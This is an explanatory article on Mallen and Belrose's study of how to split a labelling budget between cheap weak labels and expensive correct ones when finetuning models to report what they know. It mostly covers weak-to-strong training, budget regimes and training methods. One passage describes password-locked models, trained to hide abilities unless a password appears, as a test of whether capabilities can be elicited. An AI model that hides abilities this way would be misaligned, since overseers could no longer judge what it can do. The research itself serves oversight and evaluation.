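# Mallen and Belrose on Label Quantity and Quality in Eliciting a Model's Knowledge

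## What problem does the paper address?

Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a limited budget between accurate and error-prone training data when the aim is to get an AI model to report what it already knows. Both worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. In their motivating example, an AI system writes a complex program, and its developers want to know whether the code contains a security flaw. A model good enough to write the program may well be able to recognise the flaw, but the developers cannot count on it to report one without further training. That training needs examples of code correctly labelled as secure or subtly insecure. Experts can label the code, but their work is expensive, and it gets harder when AI-written code looks unlike the software in which people have found flaws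 before. The developers therefore want to know how few expert labels they need, and whether cheaper, less reliable labels can replace some of them.

Each such verdict is a label, the answer that goes with a training example. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it picks up facts and skills by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then finetune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples so that it does a particular job. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the job is always a two-way judgement, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. A high-quality label is the true answer and costs $1 in a fictitious currency, though labels for the real tasks they have in mind would cost orders of magnitude more. A weak label comes from a small language model that makes more mistakes, and in the main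 experiments it costs ten cents.

Mallen and Belrose address a problem in scalable oversight, in which people can judge an AI's work but can afford only a few accurate judgements. This sense of the term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and Buck Shlegeris (2024) had defended it a few months earlier in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Researchers also use the term for the problem of overseeing an AI whose work people couldn't judge however much they spent.

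### Weak-to-strong generalization

The idea that bad labels might be worth buying owes a lot to a result from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. They finetuned the small model on correct answers to make a weak supervisor, which then labeled a new set of questions. Then they finetuned the large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also finetuned the large model on correct answers. They treated that version's score as a ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with a supervisor that made no mistakes.

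One might expect the student to end up no better than its supervisor, since the training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors and all. Burns and colleagues had a reason to hope for more. A large pretrained model probably has a good internal grasp of the task already, in which case the labels only have to point to it. To measure how much of the distance the student covers, they defined the performance gap recovered:

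performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In a hypothetical example, if the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 0.5. A student no more accurate than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The ratio doesn't show absolute accuracy, so 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, even though the student is only one point better than its supervisor. It also doesn't account for the cost of the labels.

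In 2023 the students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 standard language datasets they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was much smaller, and often more than half when the student was one of the largest models. On chess puzzles recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were similar in size. Recovery was lowest in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer. It was usually around 10% there, which is a problem because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies trained their assistants. Burns and colleagues could improve on these figures, though no single method helped in every setting. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, an extra training term that reinforced the student's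 confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The largest student was GPT-4, so these figures are for models of that generation.

Adding more weak labels also has a limit. Burns and colleagues pointed out that with infinite data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and so be no more accurate. They saw early signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before it had gone through the training data once. Buying more cheap labels therefore can't be relied on to improve the student, even with a large budget.

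### Paying for a few better labels

One experiment in the 2023 paper came close to the question that Mallen and Belrose later asked. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, while leaving the model itself unchanged. With correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, accuracy reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. But they ran the experiment to diagnose how clearly the model represented the task, and they did not treat the correct labels as something a developer might pay for.

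That fits the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind, where correct labels are unavailable at any price, but not the situation of the developers with the suspicious code, who could hire an expert for a week. Mallen and Belrose objected that in practice neither the number of labels nor their quality is fixed, and that Burns and colleagues had not explored giving up some weak labels to buy a smaller number of better ones.

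In May 2024 a commenter on an online forum for AI safety research suggested that developers might end up training a reward model on hundreds of thousands of weak labels plus about 1,000 very good ones. In one version of the scheme, one output layer learns from the weak labels and a second learns to predict the difference between the weak label and the good one. With only 1,000 good labels to produce, a hundred skilled employees could take five days over each one and still finish in 50 days. The commenter had no experiment to support this guess and complained that experiments on the question were surprisingly scarce. EleutherAI researchers, including Mallen and Belrose, ran weak-to-strong experiments in 2024. In their October paper, Mallen and Belrose then examined whether it is best, at each budget, to buy only weak labels, only good ones, or some of each.

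### Does finetuning elicit knowledge or teach it?

How many labels are needed, and how accurate they must be, depends on whether they are meant to elicit knowledge, by getting a model to use or report what it already knows, or to teach it something new. If the model already knows which code is unsafe, the labels only have to show it which question the developers are asking, and a small or sloppy set might be enough. If it doesn't know, it has to learn which code is unsafe from the labels, so errors in them will teach it the wrong thing.

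Mallen and Belrose concede that it can be unclear whether finetuning elicits knowledge or teaches it, but argue that their tasks involve elicitation. They often found that after finetuning on a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs, a model could answer new, semantically unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy. A hundred answers about everyday situations provide almost no information about the next situation on the test. They say the best explanation is that the model had already learned something close to the function from questions to correct answers during pretraining, and finetuning got it to express that knowledge in its output.

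A toy model in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) helps show why so few examples could be enough. In it, a learner chooses among a short list of candidate rules. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could correctly reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". It already knows all of these, and one example may settle which kind of reply the task calls for. Learning from yes-or-no labels is only a little slower. If there were eight candidate rules, for example, and each label ruled out half of those remaining, three labels would leave a single rule, because log₂ 8 = 3. A model can't learn a thousand unrelated facts from so few examples.

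Experiments by other groups make the general picture credible. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the abilities were there. Finetuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. However, an ability hidden on purpose may behave differently from one that is merely hard to reach. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which seem too few to hold much new knowledge, recovered up to half of the difference between the untouched model and a fully finetuned one.

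The accuracies that Mallen and Belrose report are lower on small budgets than their argument might suggest. In their results for weak labels at 50 cents each, the strong model is Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, and accuracy is averaged over three datasets. Guessing gives 50%. The best accuracy from plain finetuning with any mix of labels was 50% on a budget of $17, 56% on $65 and 63% on $257, so 257 high-quality labels alone did no better than 63%. Most of the improvement came well after the first few hundred labels, with accuracy reaching 80% at about 1,000 high-quality labels and 87% at about 4,000.

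Part of that slow start may be due to the model's new output layer rather than missing knowledge. Mallen and Belrose gave this layer random initial values, so the first labels had to train it to express a verdict at all. Donoway and colleagues similarly distinguish learning a task's format, which is quick, from learning the capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which kept its existing output layer, reached 92% on a two-way version of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after ten finetuning examples. That looks like elicitation, although GPT-4o-mini's extra training may have made the exam unusually easy for it.

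A more serious worry is what a model can learn from thousands of labels. This problem came up before the creation of HellaSwag, one of the three datasets, in which a model must choose which of several endings best continues a short passage. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues explain in *HellaSwag* (2019) that they built it after examining why Google's BERT model had done so well on a predecessor, SWAG. With 64 training examples, BERT already beat the best earlier system, which had needed the whole training set to reach 59%. This resembles elicitation, but BERT needed more than 16,000 examples to approach human scores. When the researchers deleted the passage and shuffled the words of each ending, a BERT trained and tested on what was left still got 60.4%, where guessing gives 25%. They concluded that finetuning had mostly taught the model to pick up stylistic differences between human-written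 and machine-written endings.

HellaSwag was meant to remove those differences, but it did so only for the models of 2019. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings in 68.6% of questions, against 24.1% for the correct endings. When they removed the question or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B, a small relative of the model that Mallen and Belrose used, still chose the right ending about 47% of the time without the question, compared with 62% normally. These models had not been finetuned on HellaSwag, and training on several thousand labels could well make a stronger model better at choosing the right ending without the question.

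This exposes a gap in the argument from unrelated questions. Success on a question about a new subject shows that the model is not reusing facts from its training examples, but the model could still be relying on a regularity that runs through the whole dataset, such as clumsy wrong answers, rather than on knowledge of the subject. Even a small set of labels could lead to this, because the model may already know what machine-written text looks like, and the labels could elicit that knowledge instead of common sense.

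Accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, as Donoway and colleagues stress, because elicitation and teaching can start from the same score and both improve with more data. They propose measuring how much the model absorbs from its labels. For each training example, take the model's prediction error (its loss) just before it trains on that example, subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

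excess description length = Σ (loss before training on each example − final loss on new examples)

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 study, applied this measure across several model families and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. The measure can't be calculated from the accuracies that Mallen and Belrose published. They can reasonably infer elicitation in runs with a few dozen or a few hundred labels, but the case is much weaker for runs with thousands, which also had the highest scores. They partly acknowledge this, saying they expect their results to hold most strongly where a few examples produce broad improvement.

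Even where elicitation is the right description, the knowledge these tasks require may be among the easier kinds to elicit. Burns and colleagues warned that pretraining text probably contains many of their test tasks in some form, such as simple science questions on web forums, and Mallen and Belrose acknowledge the same limitation for current language benchmarks. People often discuss everyday situations and school science online, but they have written far less about subtle flaws in kinds of software first written by an AI. If a model knows about such flaws, eliciting that knowledge could take more labels.

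## How should a fixed budget be split between cheap and expensive labels?

The best split depends on the size of the budget. In their main experiment, with high-quality labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10, Mallen and Belrose got the highest accuracy on budgets up to $64 by buying only weak labels. At $256 and $512, buying some of each was better. From $1,024 upwards, they did best with high-quality labels alone.

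### The experiment

They turned seven standard language datasets into yes-or-no questions. Besides HellaSwag, these covered school science (SciQ), social situations (SocialIQA), reading comprehension (CosmosQA, QuAIL and BoolQ) and grammar (CoLA). Their main chart averages over all the datasets except BoolQ and CoLA, and their detailed tables average over only HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA.

Mallen and Belrose generated the weak labels with Qwen-1.5 0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They first finetuned it on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, then had it label those same examples and up to 50,500 new ones. The strong model, Llama-3 8B, is sixteen times as large. They finetuned it first on weak labels and then on correct answers to a different set of questions, a method they call sequential supervised finetuning. When a split included only one kind of label, they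 skipped the other round.

Mallen and Belrose used early stopping in both rounds. They set aside some of the labels for validation and checked the model against them at least every 50 training steps. After four checks in a row without a meaningful improvement, they ended the round and went back to the best version. In the first round the validation labels were weak too, so these checks measured Llama's agreement with Qwen rather than its accuracy. Early stopping may therefore miss the decline in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw when a student starts to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

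Validation labels rightly count towards the budget, since a developer would have to pay for them. But Mallen and Belrose did not count the 8,000 correct labels used to train Qwen, which at $1 each would have cost nearly as much as their largest budget, $8,192. Leaving them out makes sense if Qwen stands in for a cheaper human labeller who needs no training. A developer who had to train the weak labeller first would do better to train the strong model on those labels directly, since it reached 87% with about half as many. Reusing the 8,000 examples probably also makes the weak labels slightly more accurate than they would be on new examples, because Qwen was trained on the correct answers. The reused examples make up about 14% of the full pool and a larger share of the smaller datasets.

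### Why the best split changes with the budget

Diminishing returns explain this result. A budget of $64 buys 640 weak labels or 64 high-quality ones. With only 64 examples, Llama's accuracy is not far above chance. The weak labels are correct often enough to improve it, and more of them would still help even after 640, so the whole budget is best spent on weak labels. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime.

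A budget of $256 could buy 2,560 weak labels, but accuracy is levelling off by that point. The last few hundred labels add little, and the money for them improves accuracy more when spent on high-quality labels. This is the mixed regime, where the developer can afford enough weak labels to get most of their benefit but not enough high-quality labels to rely on those alone.

In the quality-dominant regime, at budgets of $1,024 and above, high-quality labels alone are enough to train the model "to near convergence", and weak labels add little. "Near convergence" somewhat overstates the result, since going from 1,000 to 4,000 high-quality labels still adds about seven points in the three-dataset tables.

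Economists have a standard way to write this kind of problem, though Mallen and Belrose don't use it. Let A be the model's accuracy, n_w and n_h the numbers of weak and high-quality labels, c_w and c_h their prices, and B the budget. The developer wants to

maximise A(n_w, n_h) subject to c_w n_w + c_h n_h = B.

If the best split includes both kinds of label, the last dollar spent on each must add the same amount of accuracy:

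(∂A/∂n_w) / c_w = (∂A/∂n_h) / c_h

When weak labels cost a tenth as much as high-quality ones, the developer should keep buying them until one more adds only a tenth as much accuracy as one more high-quality label would. If one kind of label always adds more accuracy per dollar, the whole budget should go to that kind.

The rule assumes that each extra label helps less than the one before, which isn't true at the start. Mallen and Belrose note that sequential finetuning is poorly suited to sets of fewer than a dozen examples, so the first few high-quality labels may not help at all on their own. A dozen of them would use three-quarters of a $16 budget. In practice, they tried a range of splits at each budget and compared the results.

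Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, found a similar switch in medical imaging. They trained small image classifiers on a mixture of expert labels and weak labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, a classifier trained on ten expert labels scored 0.579, and adding 50,000 weak labels raised that to 0.846. With 5,000 expert labels it scored 0.970, and adding the same weak labels lowered that to 0.874. Weak labels stopped helping at around 100 expert labels on this task, between 20 and 50 on skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 on chest X-rays.

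Weak labels did harm in Xu and colleagues' study even though they cost almost nothing. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, the best split can exclude weak labels simply because the money does more good when spent on expensive ones. One reason for the harm is that Xu and colleagues trained on both kinds of label at once, so tens of thousands of weak labels could outweigh the expert ones. In sequential finetuning, the model trains on the correct answers last, which can undo some of the damage.

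Xu and colleagues also tested a rule of adding weak labels only if a classifier trained on the expert labels alone scores below the weak labeller on a small validation set. The rule was right in 39 of 42 cases. It may not carry over to weak-to-strong training, because their labeller was much larger than the classifiers trained on its labels. A strong student can outperform its supervisor, so weak labels could still help even when the expert-only classifier already scores above the labeller.

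### The split in dollars

It is easy to misread how much money goes on weak labels in the mixed regime. The tables give the best weak fraction, which is a share of the labels and not of the money. On a budget of $257 with ten-cent weak labels, Mallen and Belrose report that sequential finetuning reached 77% accuracy at a weak fraction of 0.9. At that fraction the average label costs

0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.19,

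so the whole budget buys about 1,353 labels, of which 1,217 are weak and 135 high-quality. The weak ones cost about $122, or 47% of the money. Since 0.9 is a rounded figure, the true share of spending could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. A developer who put 90% of the *money* into weak labels would end up with about 2,300 of them and only 26 correct answers, which is a very different training set.

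The tables also show roughly how much the mixture gains. It was at least 14 points better than 257 high-quality labels alone, which did no better than 63%. Its advantage over weak labels alone is less clear. When weak labels cost one cent, $65 buys 6,500 of them, and the best result at that budget was 74%, from weak labels only. The 2,570 weak labels that $257 buys at ten cents presumably did no better, so the mixture gained about three points over weak labels alone. Results varied by one or two points between repeated runs. The gain is useful, but a developer who used only weak labels at this budget would not have lost much accuracy.

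On a $1,025 budget, the three-dataset table and the five-dataset chart nearly agree on how to split the money. The chart puts this budget in the quality-dominant regime, and the best mixture in the table spends only 4% of it on weak labels. The table lists that mixture as a weak fraction of 0.3 because it counts labels rather than dollars, and the mixture has about 421 weak labels and 983 high-quality ones. It reached 82%, compared with 80% for high-quality labels alone, and both figures vary by about two points between runs.

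Two variants of the training method also reached 82% at $1,025 with a different split. Their weak fraction was 0.9, which means nearly half the money went to weak labels. The exact split doesn't seem to matter much around this budget. This helps developers, because Mallen and Belrose chose the best splits by their accuracy on test questions with known answers, and a developer would have to pay for those answers.

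In the paper's tables, a $257 budget that could have bought 25,700 one-cent labels yielded at most 77%, while about 4,000 correct answers took Llama to 87%. Either the weak labels left much of Llama's knowledge unelicited, or the correct answers taught it something new. The first explanation would count against an earlier suggestion by EleutherAI researchers that plain weak-to-strong training might already be close to eliciting everything the strong model knew. In experiments with the same two models, they had found that Llama did better than Qwen, its supervisor, on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

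### Does the price of weak labels matter?

Mallen and Belrose say their qualitative results are "not very sensitive" to the price of weak labels. The table below gives the best accuracy of plain sequential finetuning at three prices, with the weak fraction in brackets.

| Price of a weak label | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50% (0.0) | 56% (0.9) | 63% (0.9) | 80% (0.0) | 87% (0.0) |
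| 10 cents | 60% (1.0) | 70% (1.0) | 77% (0.9) | 82% (0.3) | 87% (0.0) |
| 1 cent | 70% (1.0) | 74% (1.0) | 77% (0.9) | 82% (0.3) | 87% (0.0) |

Their claim holds up when weak labels cost between one and ten cents, at least for which kind of label to favour. It is shakier at 50 cents, where no budget is best spent entirely on weak labels and accuracy at $257 is 14 points lower than with ten-cent labels. The weak fraction of 0.0 at $17 in the 50-cent row means little, because accuracy there is 50%, the same as guessing. At $257 the weak fraction is 0.9 at all three prices, but this puts 82% of the money into weak labels at 50 cents each, 47% at ten cents and 8% at one cent.

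Some of these patterns probably come from the choice of training runs. The mixture that costs $257 with ten-cent labels would cost about $147 with one-cent labels, leaving enough for 110 more correct answers. Those should help, but the two rows are identical from $257 onwards. Most likely, Mallen and Belrose applied new prices to the same set of runs, and none of those runs was a good way to spend the money left over.

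The same limitation may make the results in the 50-cent row too low. At that price, $257 buys 514 weak labels. The ten-cent row shows that 650 weak labels or fewer were enough for 70%, and 170 or fewer for 60%, so 514 would probably have beaten the 63% in the table. The runs may well have been too widely spaced to show a quantity-dominant regime at 50 cents. The tables are better evidence for the general pattern, in which weak labels matter most on small budgets and not at all on the largest, than for the exact budgets at which the regimes change.

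### Better weak labels and larger models

Better weak labels make high-quality ones less necessary. When Mallen and Belrose replaced Qwen-1.5 0.5B with the eight-times-larger Qwen-1.5 4B, the mixed regime became less pronounced because weak labels were more useful on their own. But they kept the price of a weak label at ten cents, and a more accurate labeller would usually cost more, so a developer can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement is worth paying for.

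A larger strong model has the opposite effect, since it needs fewer correct answers. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU exam questions, using ten-cent weak labels from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model with 70.2% accuracy. Between 256 and 1,024 high-quality labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but did not reliably do so for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's finetuning service accepts, so it was in the quality-dominant regime at every budget they could test.

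That suggests both boundaries move to lower budgets as models grow. If a few dozen correct answers are enough to elicit a model's knowledge, a developer can afford them on a small budget and has less reason to buy weak labels. For a fixed task and budget, smaller models benefit more from quantity than larger ones do.

The two Llama models are easier to compare with each other than with GPT-4o-mini, which differs from them in more than its size, a figure OpenAI has not published. GPT-4o-mini's existing output layer and extra training may explain part of its head start, and OpenAI's training service may include other optimisations. Mallen and Belrose matched the Llama training to that service as closely as they could, so they had to give up early stopping. They call the results "weak evidence" that the mixed regime exists at all model sizes, and a stronger claim would be hard to support with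 one task and only two comparable models.

### Why the weak labeller's accuracy is not enough

Two weak labellers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are to a student. Suppose that one makes mistakes at random, while the other always prefers the longer answer. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples because the student can't learn a rule from them, but it can easily learn to prefer longer answers.

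Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put this idea into mathematics. They study simple students that can represent only certain patterns, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. In the cleanest case a supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

supervisor's error = learnable part + filtered part

student's error = unavoidable error + learnable part

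The unavoidable error is what the student would have even with unlimited correct labels. The filtered part never reaches the student, however large it is. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction.

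All of their experiments use synthetic data, but the medical study shows the same effect on real images. BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of the lymph-node images, and Xu and colleagues compared its labels with correct labels they had flipped at random at the same rate. Classifiers trained with the random errors scored about 0.94 to 0.96, and those trained with BiomedCLIP's errors about 0.84 to 0.85. On chest X-rays, the classifiers trained with BiomedCLIP's errors scored higher. Most of the conditions there are rare, so random flips produced far more false positives than there were real cases, while BiomedCLIP's labels still roughly indicated whether an X-ray looked abnormal.

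Qwen's mistakes are unlikely to be random either. For example, if Qwen learned to recognise clumsy wrong endings in HellaSwag, Llama could learn to do the same from Qwen's labels. A developer can't always find out which labeller is better for the student by collecting more unlabelled questions. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all the unlabelled data look identical but the best weighting of the supervisors is different. The developer would need correct labels to tell the two situations apart, and so may have to use some of the expensive labels to check the cheap ones.

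Li and Cai also work out when weak supervisors plus correct labels beat correct labels alone. In their scheme, each weak supervisor trains a student, and n correct labels determine how to combine the students. The expected error is

R + (σ² + R) × k / (n − k − 1),

where R is the error of the best possible combination, σ² is the random noise in the correct labels, and k is the number of independent ways in which the students differ, at most one less than the number of supervisors. A method that uses only the n correct labels has an average error of at least

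σ² × d / n,

where d is the task's effective dimension, roughly the number of separate things that the labels have to pin down.

Suppose, with made-up values, that σ² = 1, k = 2, d = 100 and R = 0.2, and treat d as fixed, although it changes somewhat with n. With 100 correct labels, the combined scheme has an error of about 0.22, while correct labels alone can't get below 1. With 1,000 correct labels, the combined scheme's error is still about 0.20, but the limit for correct labels alone is 0.10. That limit drops below the combined scheme's error at about 490 labels. Weak supervisors are worth having when correct labels are scarce compared with the complexity of the task and the weakly trained students already capture most of the answer.

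This resembles the move from the mixed to the quality-dominant regime, but does not derive it. The formulas assume squared error, a linear student that could represent the right answer exactly, and Gaussian data and noise. They also treat weak labels as free and depend on R, which a developer can't observe in advance. Most importantly, this scheme uses the correct labels only to weight students that have finished training. Li and Cai say that their comparison doesn't cover methods that then correct the chosen student's remaining errors, which is much closer to what the second round of sequential finetuning does. Such methods need not stop improving at R, so a mixture of labels could stay worthwhile at larger budgets than the formulas suggest.

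## Which training methods get the most from each label?

Developers can also get more from a labeling budget by changing how the model trains on the labels. Mallen and Belrose compared plain sequential finetuning with four alternatives. Putting two worked examples before every question gave the clearest improvement, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget. Most of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance.

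### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt shows the model several questions with proposed answers, each marked "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect, followed by a new question and answer to judge. This works with a handful of labels, too few for finetuning, but it can't use thousands because the prompt would exceed the available memory or the model's maximum input length.

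For two-shot finetuning, Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples before each question, then ran the usual two rounds of finetuning on these prompts.

Uncertainty sampling changes which high-quality labels the developer buys. After the weak round, the half-trained model gives each unlabelled question a probability p that the proposed answer is correct. The developer then pays for correct answers to the questions with the highest entropy,

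H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A question with p = 0.52 therefore goes ahead of one with p = 0.95.

The log-confidence loss, adapted from Burns and colleagues, changes the weak round. It makes the student less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes by mixing the student's own verdict into the training target:

loss = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αf̂)

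Here f is the student's probability that the answer is correct, w is the weak label (also a probability), and f̂ is the student's verdict, which is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets how much the student's own verdict counts. Suppose α is 0.5, the student's probability is 0.8 and the weak label is 0.3. Ordinary training would pull the student's probability towards 0.3. With the extra term, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the probability moves much less.

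In an earlier version of this loss, EleutherAI set the cut-off for rounding at the median of the last 32 predictions, so that about half the predictions fell on each side. With a fixed cut-off, a student could become confident just by judging every answer to be correct.

### How much did each method gain?

The table gives accuracy with ten-cent weak labels, averaged over HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA. Each figure is for the best split within the budget, and the error bars are standard deviations over three random seeds.

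| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential finetuning | – | 60 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| With a two-shot prompt | – | 63 ± 7 | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 | 84 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |
| With uncertainty sampling | – | 60 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| With the log-confidence loss | – | 59 ± 2 | 69 ± 3 | 76 ± 3 | 82 ± 2 | 86 ± 1 |
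| Few-shot prompt alone | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 | 58 ± 5 |

With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is roughly

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3),

where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. For the five-point gain from the two-shot prompt at $65, this comes to about 1.6 points. The gain is three times that size, so it is probably real. The two-point gain at $1,025 is only about one and a half times its standard error, and so is the two-point gain from uncertainty sampling at $257. The remaining differences between the finetuning methods are smaller still compared with their error bars.

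Differences of one point in the table should count for very little, because noise alone seems able to produce them. At $4,097 the best split includes almost no weak labels, and the log-confidence loss applies only to the weak round, so training with it is practically the same as plain finetuning. Yet its accuracy is 86%, compared with 87% for plain finetuning.

Mallen and Belrose say in their abstract that adding a few-shot prompt helps by "up to 5 percentage points", which matches the rise from 70% to 75% in the $65 column. The same rise appears at $17 with one-cent weak labels, but this is probably the same set of runs at a lower price rather than a second confirmation. With 50-cent weak labels at $257, the result is 73 ± 10 with the two-shot prompt and 63 ± 4 without it. The standard error of that ten-point gap is about six points, so Mallen and Belrose had good reason not to use it as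 their headline result.

In a post announcing the paper, Mallen wrote that a few-shot prompt "consistently" makes finetuning more sample-efficient than either finetuning or prompting alone. In the tables for ten-cent and 50-cent labels, finetuning with a few-shot prompt never does worse than plain finetuning, although the two tie at $257 with ten-cent labels. But a few-shot prompt alone did better with 50-cent labels and a $17 budget, reaching 58% while two-shot finetuning reached 51%.

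Mallen and Belrose summarise the comparison as a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no cheaper alternative matches or beats in accuracy. Three methods are on the frontier. Few-shot prompting is best on the smallest budgets, uncertainty sampling appears at the lower end of the mixed regime, and two-shot finetuning is best on most other budgets.

Few-shot prompting holds its place in the ten-cent table partly because the table has no result for finetuning at $5. Its accuracy there, 58%, is not far above guessing. The figure stays at 58% because the table repeats the best affordable result when spending more brings no improvement. With 50-cent labels, accuracy is 52% at $5 and 58% at $17, so the prompt that gave 58% probably contained between 11 and 34 examples.

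### Why would two examples help?

Mallen and Belrose think the prompt makes the task more salient, meaning that the model's activations represent it more strongly. A language model processes a passage of text in many ways, and its activations may only weakly represent whether a proposed answer is correct. If the prompt strengthens that representation, finetuning needs fewer labels to find it.

An experiment by Mallen and Belrose fits this explanation well. They varied the number and quality of the examples in the prompt, and separately the quality of the labels used for finetuning. The quality of the finetuning labels mattered a great deal, but the quality of the prompt examples hardly mattered, in line with earlier research on few-shot prompting. Even a wrong example shows the model that the task is to judge an answer, whereas wrong examples should have done harm if the prompt worked by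 teaching the model which answers were right.

The effect may also have a fairly ordinary cause. After two examples ending in "0" or "1", a language model is about to predict another "0" or "1", so its activations probably already contain an answer that the new output layer can use. Without the prompt, that layer has to separate the answer from everything else the model represents about the text. Mallen and Belrose did not measure the activations, and salience remains a hypothesis.

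EleutherAI used the same idea to explain weak-to-strong generalization. Weak labels fit the supervisor's habits, including its mistakes, better than they fit the truth. The student can still learn the truth if it starts with a strong enough leaning towards it. In Bayesian terms,

odds after training = odds before training × strength of the evidence.

As a made-up example, if the odds before training are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, and each weak label shifts them by 1% towards the supervisor's habits, the odds would be even after about 700 labels. This would explain why a student can improve at first and later get worse, as Burns and colleagues observed. A prompt that makes the true task more salient would raise the starting odds.

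Prompting may help less on the tasks that developers most need it for. Mallen and Belrose expect few-shot prompting alone to work better the more closely a task resembles pretraining text, and they think it is less likely to generalize than methods that involve training. Two-shot finetuning should suffer less from this problem, but its advantage also comes from the prompt, and all three datasets are about familiar subjects, so the experiments don't test whether that advantage holds on unfamiliar ones.

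### Choosing which correct answers to buy

Uncertainty sampling appeared to help only at a budget of $257, where the developer can afford roughly 135 high-quality labels after paying for the weak ones. With so few, it makes sense not to use them on questions the model already gets right. On smaller budgets the best split contained no high-quality labels, so there were no examples for uncertainty sampling to select. When weak labels cost 50 cents each, the advantage at $257 disappeared, with uncertainty sampling scoring 62 ± 3 and plain finetuning 63 ± 4.

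Uncertainty sampling is also awkward to use because the experts can't begin until the weak round has finished, and training then has to wait for them. Searching a large pool for uncertain questions may add to the cost. Mallen and Belrose counted each correct answer as costing $1, but questions that leave the model undecided may well be harder for people too, and an expert could need longer on each one. They suggest that combining uncertainty sampling with a few-shot prompt could improve results further, but they did not test this.

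*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies a similar principle to building a labelled dataset. An AI model labels the examples it is confident about, and experts label those it is most uncertain about. The method guarantees, with high probability, that at most a chosen fraction of the labels are wrong. It can minimise either the number of expert labels or a total cost that includes the price of querying the AI models. The guarantee doesn't extend to a student trained on the dataset, because the errors it allows may be systematic.

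### Why did the confidence loss do so little?

The log-confidence loss had looked much more promising in 2023 because it gave Burns and colleagues a big gain with their smallest supervisor and largest student. It helped much less when the two were closer in size. EleutherAI estimated where Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-3 8B would fall on the 2023 chart and found that the loss had made little difference there.

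EleutherAI's experiments with this pair had similar results. The log-confidence loss did better than ordinary weak-to-strong training on 16 of the 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The average improvement was not statistically significant (p = .135 on a one-sided paired t-test). A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079.

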